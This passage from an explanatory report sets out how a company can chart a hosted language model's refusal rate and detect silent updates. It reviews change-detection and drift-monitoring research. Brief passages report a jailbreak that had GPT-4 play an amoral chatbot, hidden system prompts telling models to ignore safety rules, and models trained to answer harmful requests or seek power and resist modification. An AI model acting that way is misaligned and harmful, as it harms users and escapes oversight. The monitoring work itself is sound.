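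In practice the standard deviation may be larger than 2.9 points, because the answers in one run are not fully independent. If serving conditions move the whole day's refusal rate with a standard deviation of s, the total is

√(2.9² + s²).

With s at 2 points, for example, the total comes to 3.5 points.

The size of s at real endpoints is uncertain. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 and found no lasting drift, but daily and weekly cycles together accounted for about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages and moved the score over a range of 0.14. They suggest that server load is the cause, since a provider might save computing power at busy times in ways that make answers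 worse, but they did not observe the servers.

The paper's own figures give some reason to doubt the size of these cycles. The strengths of the six cycles add up to 0.0014. If that is 20.3% of the total variance, the total is about 0.0069. The individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten independent answers would have a variance of 0.260²/10, or 0.0068, even if time of day made no difference. That leaves very little variance for the cycles to explain. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) also found that GPT-4.1's average results were fairly stable over five days, although responses came faster at the weekend.

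The company therefore has to measure the variation at its own endpoint. It could send 25 of the questions every three hours, so that each daily run covers busy and quiet times, and continue for four weeks, so that the baseline includes each day of the week four times. It would then calculate the standard deviation of the 28 daily rates. If this is far below 2.9 points, the company should check whether its software is returning stored answers instead of sending new requests.

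Suppose the measured standard deviation is 3.5 points. If the company used the formula's 2.9 points instead, its three-standard-deviation limits would be 21.3% and 38.7%. If 3.5 is the true figure, this chart would give a false alarm about every 80 days instead of every 370. But four weeks of data give only a rough estimate. Even if the true standard deviation were 2.9 points, about one baseline in fifteen would give a figure of 3.5 or more. The company should revise its estimate as it collects more data from weeks when the model hasn't changed.

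### A move from 30% to 35%

Suppose the provider changes the model overnight and the average refusal rate rises to 35%. With a standard deviation of 3.5 points, this is a shift of 1.4 standard deviations. The table gives average waits in days, assuming that daily results are roughly normal and independent and that their scatter does not change.

| Rule | Signals when | Days to detect 35% | Days between false alarms |
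|---|---|---|---|
| 1-3s | One day is above 40.5% or below 19.5% | 17 | 370 |
| 2-2s | Two days in a row are above 37%, or both are below 23% | 16 | about 990 |
| 1-3s and 2-2s together | Either of these happens | 10 | about 280 |
| EWMA, λ = 0.2, L = 2.94 | The weighted average is above 33.4% or below 26.6% | 6 | 465 |

The EWMA is fastest because it adds up evidence from days that look normal by themselves. If the rate were exactly 35% every day, neither the 1-3s nor the 2-2s rule would ever signal, because both need chance to push some results higher. The weighted average would start at 30% and rise to 31.0%, 31.8%, 32.4%, 33.0%, 33.4% and then 33.7%. The fifth value is just below the unrounded limit of 33.43%, so the alarm comes on the sixth day.

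The 1-3s rule has a 5.8% chance of signalling each day, so about one time in six it would give no alarm for a month. This rule is a poor choice on its own for a company that considers a five-point rise important.

Increasing the set to 400 questions of the same kind lowers the total standard deviation only from 3.5 to 2.9 points, because the sampling part falls from 2.9 to 2.1 but the serving part stays at 2. Beyond 400 questions, the company gains more by spreading its requests over different times, provided that the serving variation is short-lived. If one configuration stays in use for several days, successive results will resemble each other and the EWMA will give more false alarms than the table indicates.

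A single chart of the average can also miss changes that cancel out. An update might lower the refusal rate from 50% to 37.5% on one group of questions and raise it from 10% to 17.5% on the other, so the overall rate would fall by only 2.5 points. Laboratories have a similar problem when they measure several controls. *Use of Hoteling's T2 multivariate control chart* (Ialongo, 2025) combines three control levels for an epilepsy drug into one chart, using a statistic called Hotelling's T².

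For two groups of questions, T² is calculated from their distances from the baseline, d₁ and d₂, their standard deviations, σ₁ and σ₂, and the correlation r between them:

T² = [(d₁/σ₁)² − 2r(d₁/σ₁)(d₂/σ₂) + (d₂/σ₂)²]/(1 − r²)

In the example, sampling and shared serving variation give standard deviations of 5.4 points for the 50% group and 3.6 for the 10% group, with a correlation of 0.21. If a run shows exactly the changes described above, T² is 12.2. This exceeds 11.8, the limit that would give the same false-alarm rate as the 1-3s rule, so the chart signals. Charting the two groups separately is simpler. One would be 2.3 standard deviations low and the other 2.1 high, which breaks the R-4s rule. That rule can detect groups moving apart, though it adds little when every control moves together.

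### When to set a new baseline

After an update, the old baseline may no longer describe the system. Li and Plebani recommend reassessing a medical model's performance whenever its developers retrain it, alter a threshold or change how data reach it. The helpline company has good reason to set a new baseline after a declared update, but it should first compare the new model with the old one. Otherwise it would accept the new refusal rate as normal without deciding whether customers would tolerate it.

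If both snapshots are available, the company can send its questions to both for several weeks before switching. If the provider replaces the old model at once, the company has to start with a provisional baseline. After seven daily runs, the standard error of the new mean would be about 1.3 points. In the meantime, the company can use the old estimate of serving variation, with wide limits because the new system may vary more.

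The company should also check whether the questions are still borderline. If a new model refuses nearly all of them, the chart will hardly show any further increase in refusals. The company would then need new questions, and should send the old and new sets together for a while to see how their results relate.

An unexplained alarm is a bad reason to reset the chart's baseline. If the refusal rate rises to 35% without notice and the company promptly adopts 35% as its baseline, the alarms will stop, but the problem will remain. The company would do better to keep the old limits until it has found the cause or decided to accept the change. It should record that decision on the chart along with the old mean.

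Resetting the baseline on a fixed schedule can hide slow drift. If the refusal rate climbs by one point every four weeks and the company recalculates its baseline from the previous four weeks each time, a new result will on average be only one point, or about 0.3 standard deviations, above the current baseline. The 1-3s rule would signal about every 260 days, compared with every 370 days if nothing were changing. After a year, the refusal rate could have risen from 30% to 43% with perhaps one or two alarms, which the company might easily dismiss as false.

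Garcia-Lorite and Merino propose comparing each new set of responses with either the previous period or the original baseline. Their measure, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all possible responses. If each response is classed as either a refusal or an answer, the distance is the change in the refusal rate, so a move from 30% to 35% gives a distance of 0.05. They do not test the two comparisons on a model that drifts, but the arithmetic above is a good reason to make both. Comparing with the previous period shows sudden changes, and comparing with the original baseline shows how far the model has moved in total. In the drifting example, an EWMA chart against the original baseline would probably signal within the first four months.

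### The nearest precedents in medicine

Van Rossum and colleagues published a similar method in *Scenario-based multi-parametric QC* (June 2026). They developed it for mSTOP, a machine-learning model that predicts which patients with non-small cell lung cancer will not respond to immunotherapy. According to Omnicuris, a medical education site, the method uses fixed scenarios from the model's original clinical validation studies as controls, and an automated check compares the current inputs and outputs with the values on record.

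Validation studies are a sensible source of controls because they show how the model performed on cases whose outcome is known. A related test called STOP uses tumour markers, substances in the blood that can indicate how a cancer is developing. *Tumour markers in lung cancer*, by Van Delft, Schuurbiers and colleagues, explains that the test can identify patients with no lasting benefit as early as six weeks into treatment. Schuurbiers, van Delft and colleagues (2025) then tested its predictions in a separate study, *External validation of a serum tumor marker algorithm*. The helpline company could likewise save the questions and graded answers from its first tests of the model and use some as controls.

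Input checks also apply to language models. If a laboratory system sends a tumour-marker result in the wrong unit, the prediction will be wrong even though the model has not changed. Similarly, a software update at the helpline company might alter the instructions sent with each question. The company can compare the saved requests to rule out this cause before it blames the provider.

A prediction model with fixed weights should give the same output for the same numbers, so a different result in one scenario is enough to reveal a fault. A language model's answers vary, so the company has to compare rates. Omnicuris gives no figures for the faults the method caught or for its false alarms, so mSTOP is better support for the design than for its effectiveness.

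A much larger study shows how widely answers to a fixed prompt can vary. In *ChatGPT and reference intervals*, Meyer, Schömig and Streichert (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o for the reference intervals of 121 laboratory measurements, the ranges of results that doctors expect in healthy people. Every prompt described a 30-year-old man or woman of the same height and weight and asked for two numbers and a unit in a fixed format. They sent each prompt to each model 100 times per session, twice a day for five days, for a total of 726,000 requests.

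The median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean) was 26.5% for the lower limit of the interval and 15.8% for the upper limit. For comparison, Barry's first cholesterol control, with a standard deviation of 4 and a mean of 200, has a coefficient of variation of 2%. The newest of the three models, GPT-4o, varied much less than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Answers also varied less for measurements that laboratories have standardised well, such as pH, than for poorly standardised tumour markers.

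A control chart can still work despite such variation, because averages vary less than single answers. With a coefficient of variation of 26.5%, a 10% change in the mean is 0.4 standard deviations of a single answer, but 3.8 standard deviations of the average of 100 independent answers. The study suggests that a user who charts numerical answers should send each prompt many times per run and calculate separate limits for each question.

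Meyer and colleagues analysed only 246,842 of the 726,000 responses. They left out 75 measurements because the models did not give the unit consistently, sometimes differing only in spelling ("liter" and "litre"), and 8% of all responses were in the wrong format. They acknowledge that these exclusions may have led them to underestimate the variation. A monitor that drops unreadable responses could miss an update that makes them more common, so it should also chart their share of all responses.

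### Charting patients, and charting users

Laboratories can also monitor an analyser without control material by using patients' results, a method called patient-based real-time quality control. A single patient's cholesterol result is little help in judging the analyser, but the average over many patients should stay about the same from week to week. If it moves, the analyser may have drifted. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative study on the quality control effectiveness of AI-PBRTQC and traditional PBRTQC*, trace the method to the "average of normals" method of 1965 and say its main purpose is to assist conventional quality control.

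The software first discards results outside set limits, called truncation limits, so that a few very sick patients do not distort the average. It then updates an EWMA with each remaining result and gives an alarm if the average moves too far. λ, the weight given to each new result, is usually small. Dong and colleagues chose 0.02 for four of their six tests, which gives the average about a tenth of the standard deviation of the individual results.

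Truncation limits have a large effect on false alarms. For cholesterol at that weight, Dong and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 22% with limits of 2.79 and 6.4 millimoles per litre, set by a standard statistical method, and zero with limits of 2.84 and 5.87, set by a commercial AI system. The result needs independent confirmation, because the comparison rests on only nine faults across all six tests and the paper's listed affiliations include a medical technology company that appears to be the system's supplier.

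In the most striking case Dong and colleagues report, the patient average for cholesterol gave an alarm on 19 September, three days before the control samples showed a significant error. The laboratory traced the problem to a reagent that had been open too long. Dong and colleagues conclude that the patient average was more sensitive, but they date this fault to 22 September in their list of faults. By their definition, the earlier alarm would therefore be a false positive, unless the reagent had begun to deteriorate before that date.

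The helpline company can apply the same idea to its ordinary traffic by charting the share of customers' requests that the model refuses. This needs no extra requests, and the provider cannot single out control prompts because there are none. Commutability is also no longer a problem, because the chart is based on real requests. The equivalent of truncation would be a cap on how many requests from one customer count towards the average, so that a faulty script sending the same question 5,000 times does not set off an alarm.

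High traffic lets such a chart detect changes quickly, but it also causes frequent false alarms because the chart has more chances to cross a limit. Suppose the model normally refuses 3% of requests and the company uses an EWMA with λ = 0.001, updated after every request. The average then has a standard deviation of 0.38 percentage points. With limits at three standard deviations and 20,000 requests a day, the chart would give a false alarm about every two days. With limits at four standard deviations, false alarms would be weeks apart, and the chart would still detect a rise in the refusal rate from 3% to 5% within a few hours.

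Traffic can also reveal small changes that affect several products. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, note that hospitals may not know when a vendor updates a model's weights. They propose pooling results from tasks that rely on the same ability. In their hypothetical example, a model occasionally omits information from hospital summaries, visit notes and discharge instructions, but too rarely for any one task to show a clear problem. If three independent charts each shift by 1 standard deviation, their average shifts by 1.7 of its own standard deviations, and the 1-3s rule detects the shift after an average of 10 results instead of 44. Kellogg and colleagues leave the choice of alarm thresholds to future work.

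The main weakness of charting traffic is that the mix of users can change too. Suppose the model refuses 2% of requests from the public, which make up 90% of the helpline's traffic, and 20% of requests from addiction clinics, which make up the other 10%. The overall refusal rate is 3.8%. If the clinics' share doubles to 20%, the overall rate rises to 5.6%, even though the model treats each group as before. The company can correct for this by charting the two groups separately, or by calculating the overall rate with their shares held fixed.

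That works only for differences that the company knows about and records. Small details about a user can matter. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino added the user's age to their question about the best album, the model's top answer changed from *The Dark Side of the Moon* to *Abbey Road* somewhere between the ages of 60 and 70. If a service gradually attracted older users, its answers would drift even if the model stayed the same. Li and Plebani recommend monitoring incoming data for changes as well as outputs, and the company could likewise track the length, language and topics of its customers' requests.

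Control prompts help here because they stay the same when the users change. Comparing the two charts narrows down the possible causes.

| Control prompts | Ordinary traffic | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rate changes | Rate changes | The model or its serving system has changed |
| Rate is steady | Rate changes | The users have changed, or the controls do not cover what changed in the model |
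| Rate changes | Rate is steady | The change affects the controls more than real use, or traffic is too varied to show it |

If the refusal rate rises on customers' requests but not on the control prompts, the company can hold the questions constant by resending a random sample of last month's real requests and comparing the refusal rate with last month's. If the rate on these old requests has also risen, the model has probably changed in a way that the control prompts missed, and some of the requests would make good additions to the control set. If it has not, the cause is more likely a change in what customers are asking. The company needs permission to store requests for this purpose, which may be hard to get for questions about people's medicines.

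## Experiments with deliberately altered models

The helpline company cannot make its provider update the model to test whether its chart would catch the change. Researchers can run this kind of test on open models, whose weights anyone can download. They alter the model, send it the same prompts as before and see whether a monitor signals. Most of these experiments concern change detection, which means testing whether an endpoint's outputs differ at all from before. The company's refusal chart does behaviour tracking, which means following the rate of one defined behaviour over time. A method can be excellent at change detection without showing the company whether its customers are worse off.

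### Comparing samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a method that later experiments use as a yardstick. The user collects responses to a fixed set of prompts, either from the endpoint at an earlier date or from a trusted copy of the model, and collects a second set later. For every pair of responses to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same token. It averages the counts for pairs within the old set, pairs within the new set, and pairs that take one response from each. The distance between the two sets, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is then

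MMD = (average within old) + (average within new) − 2 × (average between old and new).

Suppose a model starts its answer with "Sorry" 30% of the time and "The" 70% of the time, and an update makes the two equally likely. If we compare only the first word, two old responses match with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, two new responses match with probability 0.5, and an old and a new response match with probability 0.5. The MMD is 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08. Without the update, it would be zero apart from sampling noise.

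To allow for that noise, the program can run a permutation test, which repeatedly mixes the two sets, splits them at random and recalculates the MMD. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value as large as the original split did, the test signals a change. A false-alarm rate of 5% is reasonable for a single audit, but a daily check would give a false alarm about every 20 days.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on five open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The models continued 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, writing up to 50 tokens each time at temperature 1. Some of the altered versions had a watermark, a slight bias in word choice that lets a provider recognise its own text. Others were quantized, storing the weights with fewer digits to save money. With ten responses per prompt, the median detection probability was 77.4%, though the test was much less likely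 to detect the mildest quantization, to 16 bits.

The test also detected fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. It detected the change in Llama 3 8B more than half the time after 42 training steps on computer code, even though the test prompts were unrelated to code. Replacing one model with another was even easier to detect, except within the Llama family, where the test detected about three-quarters of replacements.

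A user of an open model can also run an authentic copy and compare the endpoint with it. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each of 100 ordinary user questions once to the endpoint and 100 times to the local copy. To score how predictable each response is, they use the local copy to rank all possible tokens at each position from most to least likely, then average the logarithms of the ranks of the tokens that appear.

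For each question, the program ranks the endpoint's score among the 100 local scores and expresses the rank as a fraction between 0 and 1. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the 100 fractions, one per question, should be spread evenly. The Cramér–von Mises test checks whether they are. Because each question goes to the endpoint only once and looks like normal traffic, a provider would find it hard to treat the test questions differently.

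Zhu and colleagues tested three small models, simulating a provider that sent only some requests to a quantized version. They averaged the detection probability over all shares of requests sent to that version, from 0 to 100%. For 4-bit versions, the average was 0.39 to 0.64 with the rank-based test and 0.21 to 0.63 with the MMD test. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit versions, and for two of the three models the rank-based test averaged 0.05, the same as a test with a 5% false-alarm rate that can detect nothing.

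### Reading the probabilities

Estimating token probabilities from sampled text takes many samples. If an update raises the probability of a token from 30% to 31%, a user who sees only the chosen tokens needs more than 30,000 responses from before the update and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. But some endpoints directly report the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

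Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a monitor on these reports. It sends a single letter, "x", and requests one token in reply. It repeats this ten times for the baseline and ten times for the check, because the reported values fluctuate with server load. For each token i that appears in any report, it averages the log probabilities before (aᵢ) and after (bᵢ). The test statistic is the average gap over all n tokens,

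S = (1/n) Σ|aᵢ − bᵢ|,

and a permutation test shows whether S is larger than chance would produce. One letter is enough because training usually changes weights throughout the model, so even an unrelated prompt gets slightly different probabilities.

Chauvin and colleagues created a benchmark called TinyChange to find out how small a change the method could detect. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them, in steps that double in size. They applied it to five models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights, which gave 290 variants. They also mixed the test prompts with real users' requests in each batch to reproduce the variation a live server would show.

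The AUC (area under the curve) summarises the results. It is the probability that comparing the original model with an altered version gives a higher score than comparing the original with itself. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Log probability tracking had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a small benchmark of 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for model equality testing. Its lead over the algebra questions is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (0.864 to 0.958 for log probability tracking and 0.802 to 0.944 for the algebra questions). Its advantage is clearer for small alterations. The smallest deletion it reliably detected was about one weight in a thousand, compared with one in sixteen for the algebra questions and half of the weights for model equality testing. Log probability tracking also used fewer than 50 tokens per check, compared with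 more than 200,000 for the algebra questions.

The algebra test also detects changes, although it is made from a benchmark. It averages the absolute change in accuracy on each question, so an update that raised accuracy on ten questions and lowered it equally on ten others would trigger the alarm even though the total score stayed the same.

### Why a tie is so sensitive

Most endpoints do not report probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gets nearly the same sensitivity from text alone by using border inputs, prompts for which the model's two most likely tokens have almost equal probabilities.

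A model gives every token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. If the leading token is ahead of its only serious rival by a gap g, its probability at temperature T is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)).

The log-odds of the leading token are therefore g/T, and an update that changes the gap by a small amount δ moves them by δ/T. By the formula that favoured questions with a 50% refusal rate for the helpline's control set, the size of the change relative to the noise is about

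(δ/T)√[p(1 − p)].

When two tokens tie, p is 0.5 at every temperature, so the ratio is δ/(2T) and grows without limit as the temperature falls. When one token leads, p approaches 1 so quickly at low temperatures that the ratio shrinks to zero.

Suppose an update widens the gap between two tokens' logits by 0.1. If the tokens were tied, the favored token's probability rises from 50% to 52.5% at temperature 1, to 73% at temperature 0.1 and to 99.995% at temperature 0.01. If one token already led by 1, its probability rises from 73% to 75% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.1, it rises from 99.995% to 99.998%, a change too small to notice.

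Exact ties should almost never happen, but they do in practice because limited numerical precision rounds similar scores to the same value. Variation in batch size can then make identical requests return different outputs, which makes border inputs easy to find. This noise could also cause false alarms, since a lasting change in server load might make one output more common without any model update.

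Chauvin and colleagues looked for border inputs by sending 20,000 very short prompts to each of nine open models, three times each at temperature zero, and keeping the prompts that produced more than one answer. They found between 105 and 1,182 per model. The monitor samples five of these prompts 50 times each for the baseline and three times each at every check. When two answers are equally likely, three samples will all match a quarter of the time, so a missing answer on one prompt is only weak evidence that the model has changed. The monitor therefore averages the total variation distance, which Garcia-Lorite and Merino also use, over the five prompts.

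On an extended version of TinyChange, border inputs gave an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.2 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The next best text-only method, model equality testing at temperature zero, reached 0.61 at the same cost. For models fine-tuned for just one step, border inputs still gave an AUC of 0.87.

Neither method would work as designed on a model such as GPT-6 Astra, which hides its token probabilities and accepts no custom temperature. Their sensitivity figures also come from models with at most 9 billion weights. The mathematics of ties applies to models of any size, but it does not establish how often ties occur in a large commercial model.

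### Checking the same endpoint again and again

Most of these experiments compare two versions only once. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, tested a system called Stability Monitor that checks repeatedly, as a control chart does. At each check it sends 800 requests, each for a few tokens, using the same prompts for every endpoint. A second program turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and similar responses get similar lists.

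For each prompt, the system calculates the energy distance between the baseline responses and the new ones. This is twice the average distance between a baseline response and a new one, minus both the average distance between two baseline responses and the average distance between two new ones. The system sums the results for all prompts and gets a p-value from a permutation test. It then combines the p-values from successive checks into a running measure of evidence and signals when this crosses a threshold. Small differences can therefore accumulate across checks, as they do in a CUSUM.

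Leshin and colleagues ran a model on their own server, had a monitor check it every hour, and then changed the setup without adjusting the monitor. The monitor signalled at the next check after they replaced Qwen with Llama, moved to a newer version of Qwen, switched the serving software or quantized a model to 8 bits. It took 18 checks to signal after they lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. This change is subtle because a token with a 70% chance would rise only to about 73% if there were just one other possible token.

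These results are encouraging, but the paper describes only one example of each change, which is too few to estimate a detection probability, and four of the five changes were fairly large. An unrepresentative baseline would also bias every later check, as it does with a CUSUM.

After each alarm, the system adopts the newest responses as its baseline. This works for logging when an endpoint changed, but not for the helpline company's refusal chart, because an unexplained alarm there should not reset the baseline.

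| Method | Sent to the endpoint at each check | Access needed | Result on planted changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | 250 responses of up to 50 tokens | Text | 77.4% median detection of quantization and watermarks |
| Rank-based test | 100 responses of up to 30 tokens | Text, and a local copy of the model | 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit versions, averaged over the share of altered requests |
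| Log probability tracking | 10 single tokens | Token probabilities | AUC 0.915 |
| Border inputs | 15 single tokens | Text at very low temperature | AUC 0.9 |
| Stability Monitor | 800 responses of a few tokens | Text | Four of five changes at the next check |

The planted changes differed from one experiment to another, so the last column does not rank the methods.

### Different does not mean worse

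None of these tests measures whether an endpoint has become worse at anything. In model equality testing, this is because of what the program counts, and Gao and colleagues point out that the user could count something else, such as whether each response passes an automatic check. If the program scored each refusal as 1 and each answer as 0, the MMD would become the average squared change in refusal rate over the prompts, and the test would track a behaviour. It would also miss every change that didn't affect refusals. Gao and colleagues treat this as a loss of power, but it is an advantage for a company that cares only about refusals.

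*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring as choosing a score tied to safety or the task, then estimating the score's normal behaviour, and only then applying a rule for raising alarms. Change detection leaves out the first step, and several of the experiments show the consequences.

Trivial differences in text cause some alarms. Zhu and colleagues found that one provider's version of Mistral 7B omitted the space at the start of each response. The MMD test compares text position by position, so it signalled every time. After they restored the space, it signalled in only 21% of trials. Even real differences in text are a poor guide to differences in quality. On a set of programming problems, the MMD between two versions of a model accounted for only 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy.

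The tests also respond in much the same way to harmless and harmful training. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 500 examples, the rank-based test detected the change within the first pass through the data, whether the examples were ordinary instructions or harmful answers. It also detected hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its safety rules, with scores of 0.86 to 0.90. But a user could not have determined from the alarm which of these changes had happened.

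Whether an alarm is false can depend on what the user wants to detect. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added system prompts to models without changing their weights. Model equality testing signalled a change in 67% of cases and the rank-based test in 53%. Wang and colleagues count these as false alarms because they want to catch providers who substitute a different model. Their own test looks at which of several equivalent tools a model picks for a task, such as one of three calendar programs, and signalled a change in only 7% of cases. For the helpline company, a new system prompt is a silent change that could easily affect refusals, so the alarms would be correct and Wang and colleagues' test would have missed most of the changes.

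Missing a change that affects behaviour is the more dangerous error. Many companies fine-tune with LoRA, which saves computation by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. All the methods in the first TinyChange experiment had trouble detecting it. In one small model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Log probability tracking responds to how far the probabilities have moved, so it can miss a small LoRA update regardless of how the update affects the model's behaviour.

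This is partly because TinyChange uses the same very low learning rate, one millionth, for LoRA and for ordinary fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues also used LoRA, but with a learning rate a hundred times higher, and their test detected the change early. LoRA updates can therefore be detected in at least some settings. However, the size of an update is a poor guide to its importance. In an extreme case, *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) describes models trained so that one further step on harmless data makes them answer harmful requests.

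Change detection is still useful as an early warning. Chauvin and colleagues recommend running log probability tracking often and investigating more fully when it signals a change. The helpline company could do this by sending its refusal questions several times on the day of an alarm. It should also keep its daily refusal chart, because otherwise it would not investigate changes that the tracking missed.

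### Planting a change in behaviour

An experiment from October 2026 comes closest to what the helpline company needs. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) altered models to make them behave worse, then measured the behaviours themselves. Kaplan fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions and answers. Each version had a different share of subtly harmful answers, from none to all. The training set stayed the same size, so any difference between versions came from the harmful content.

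The control prompts covered three behaviours. Thirty questions, each in six wordings, tested whether the model would turn down chances to gain more resources or influence than its task required. Another thirty tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified. The last 35 were plainly harmful requests that the model should refuse. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, graded the responses.

Kaplan first ran every version twice to measure how much the results varied when nothing had changed. On the questions about resources and influence, the two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant for 2 of 40 versions, which is what chance would produce. The grader contributed only 2% to 16% of the variability, so adding questions would improve precision more than finding a better grader would.

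After training on entirely harmful data, Qwen's share of acceptable answers about resources and influence fell from 95.6% in the unmodified model to 84.5%, and its refusals of harmful requests fell from 87% to 62%. Kaplan did not run a control chart, but a difference of 3 points between runs suggests a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points for a single run. If so, the 1-3s rule would have roughly a 75% to 99% chance of catching the 11-point fall on the first run after the change.

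An overall score would have been much less useful. In a preliminary run, Kaplan combined seven kinds of behaviour into one score. The fully harmful version scored only 2.6 points lower, which was within the noise, even though its score on resources and influence fell by about 18 points. This is good evidence for charting each behaviour separately.

The most important result is that as few as 256 tokens of reasoning masked most of the damage from training on harmful answers. With reasoning on, the version of Qwen3.5-9B trained on 75% harmful answers scored almost the same as one trained only on correct answers, but with reasoning off it scored 30 points lower. A control chart based only on tests with reasoning on would have missed this change, even though it would have affected customers who used the model with reasoning off.

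The reasoning setting also affects the chart directly. In the version trained only on correct advice, cutting reasoning from 4,096 tokens to none lowered the share of acceptable answers from 97% to 84%. Training only on harmful advice had about as large an effect with reasoning on. Providers do change this setting, as OpenAI did by accident in January 2026, so a user who saw such a fall could not tell from the chart alone whether reasoning had been cut or the model had been trained on harmful advice.

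Kaplan's comparisons also rely on a version with the same amount of harmless training, which a customer does not have. With reasoning off, the version trained on 25% harmful answers scored 5 points below its harmless counterpart but about the same as the unmodified Qwen, at 83%. A customer could have compared it only with the unmodified model and would have seen no change. However, even training on correct medical advice made Llama refuse 19 percentage points fewer harmful requests, and a refusal chart would rightly have signalled this damage.

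Measurements of a model's internal activity are also hard to interpret. Kaplan measured how far the models' internal activity shifted in a direction associated with seeking power. In Qwen, training on correct advice caused a shift about twice as large as the further shift caused by harmful content, but did not make the model's answers about resources and influence any worse.

Kaplan fine-tuned small models and did not test any commercial provider's updates. None of these experiments ran a daily control chart while someone altered a defined behaviour behind the endpoint. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) applied a CUSUM and other alarm rules to deliberately introduced drift, but the drift built up within long conversations. The rules were developed on GPT-4o mini and then applied unchanged to two other models. The CUSUM detected the drift in 6 of 18 conversations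 with Llama 3 70B and in 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simple threshold on another score detected it in 11 and 16 conversations, respectively, but also gave false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without drift. Limits that suit one model can evidently fail on another, so a user who monitors several endpoints needs a separate baseline for each.

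## What monitoring of live services has found

Only the provider of a live service knows what changed and when, whereas in the experiments with altered models the researchers made the changes themselves. An alarm on a live service could therefore come from a silent change, an announced change that the person running the monitor overlooked, or noise. Researchers have looked for changes in live services by testing the same behaviours on two dates and by running change detection continuously on many endpoints.

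### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known comparison of hosted models at two dates. It tested the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same eight sets of tasks, and many of GPT-4's results changed substantially.

| Task | GPT-4 in March | GPT-4 in June |
|---|---|---|
| Tells primes from composite numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
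| Counts "happy numbers", an arithmetic puzzle | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Answers sensitive questions it should refuse | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Gives an opinion in a survey | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Writes code that runs as returned and passes the tests | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Answers multi-step questions using a search tool | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Passes questions from a US medical exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |

Some of these drops came from changes in how the model responded, not from lost ability. The prompts for the two arithmetic tasks told the model to reason step by step. The March version did so, while the June version usually just gave an answer, and the average response to the prime-number questions fell from 638 characters to 4. When Chen and colleagues removed the instruction, the March version scored only 59.6% on primes, not far above guessing, and 27.0% on happy numbers, below the June version's 32.0%.

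The prime-number result also depended on which numbers were in the test. In the first version of the paper, Chen and colleagues reported a fall in accuracy from 97.6% to 2.4%. The revised test has 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, and the June version of the model called almost all of them composite. A model that does this will score close to zero on a list of primes and about 50% on an even mixture, though its behaviour is the same in both tests.

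The code result reversed when Chen and colleagues removed everything except the code from the responses. The June version had put its code between marks that chat windows use to display code, and these marks stopped the code from running. After the removal, the March version still passed on 52% of problems, and the June version passed on 70%. That gain is uncertain with only 50 problems, but the apparent collapse in programming ability was a change of format. It was still a serious fault for a customer whose program ran the responses directly.

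A second objection is that Chen and colleagues compared two versions that OpenAI offered under different dates, so they did not observe a silent change. Chauvin and colleagues note that these were "explicitly not the same version". The results show what could happen to a customer when OpenAI switches an undated model name to the next version, but they are not evidence that OpenAI altered a model while promising to keep it fixed.

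The remaining findings show that successive versions of one product can differ greatly in behaviours that users care about. GPT-4 became less willing to answer sensitive questions, and a popular jailbreak, which asks the model to play an amoral chatbot, got answers to 78% of them in March but 31% in June. Between the two versions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to the opinion survey changed. Repeating the survey on the same version, which gives a rough measure of noise, changed 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June.

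Comparing scores from only two dates cannot show whether a change was sudden. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's monthly scores and found changes between March and April and between June and July, with little movement in between. On a reading test, for instance, the score fell from 58.07 in March to 48.20 in April. Control charts are best at detecting abrupt, lasting changes like these, although monthly averages cannot show the day a change occurred.

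### The same name, two months apart

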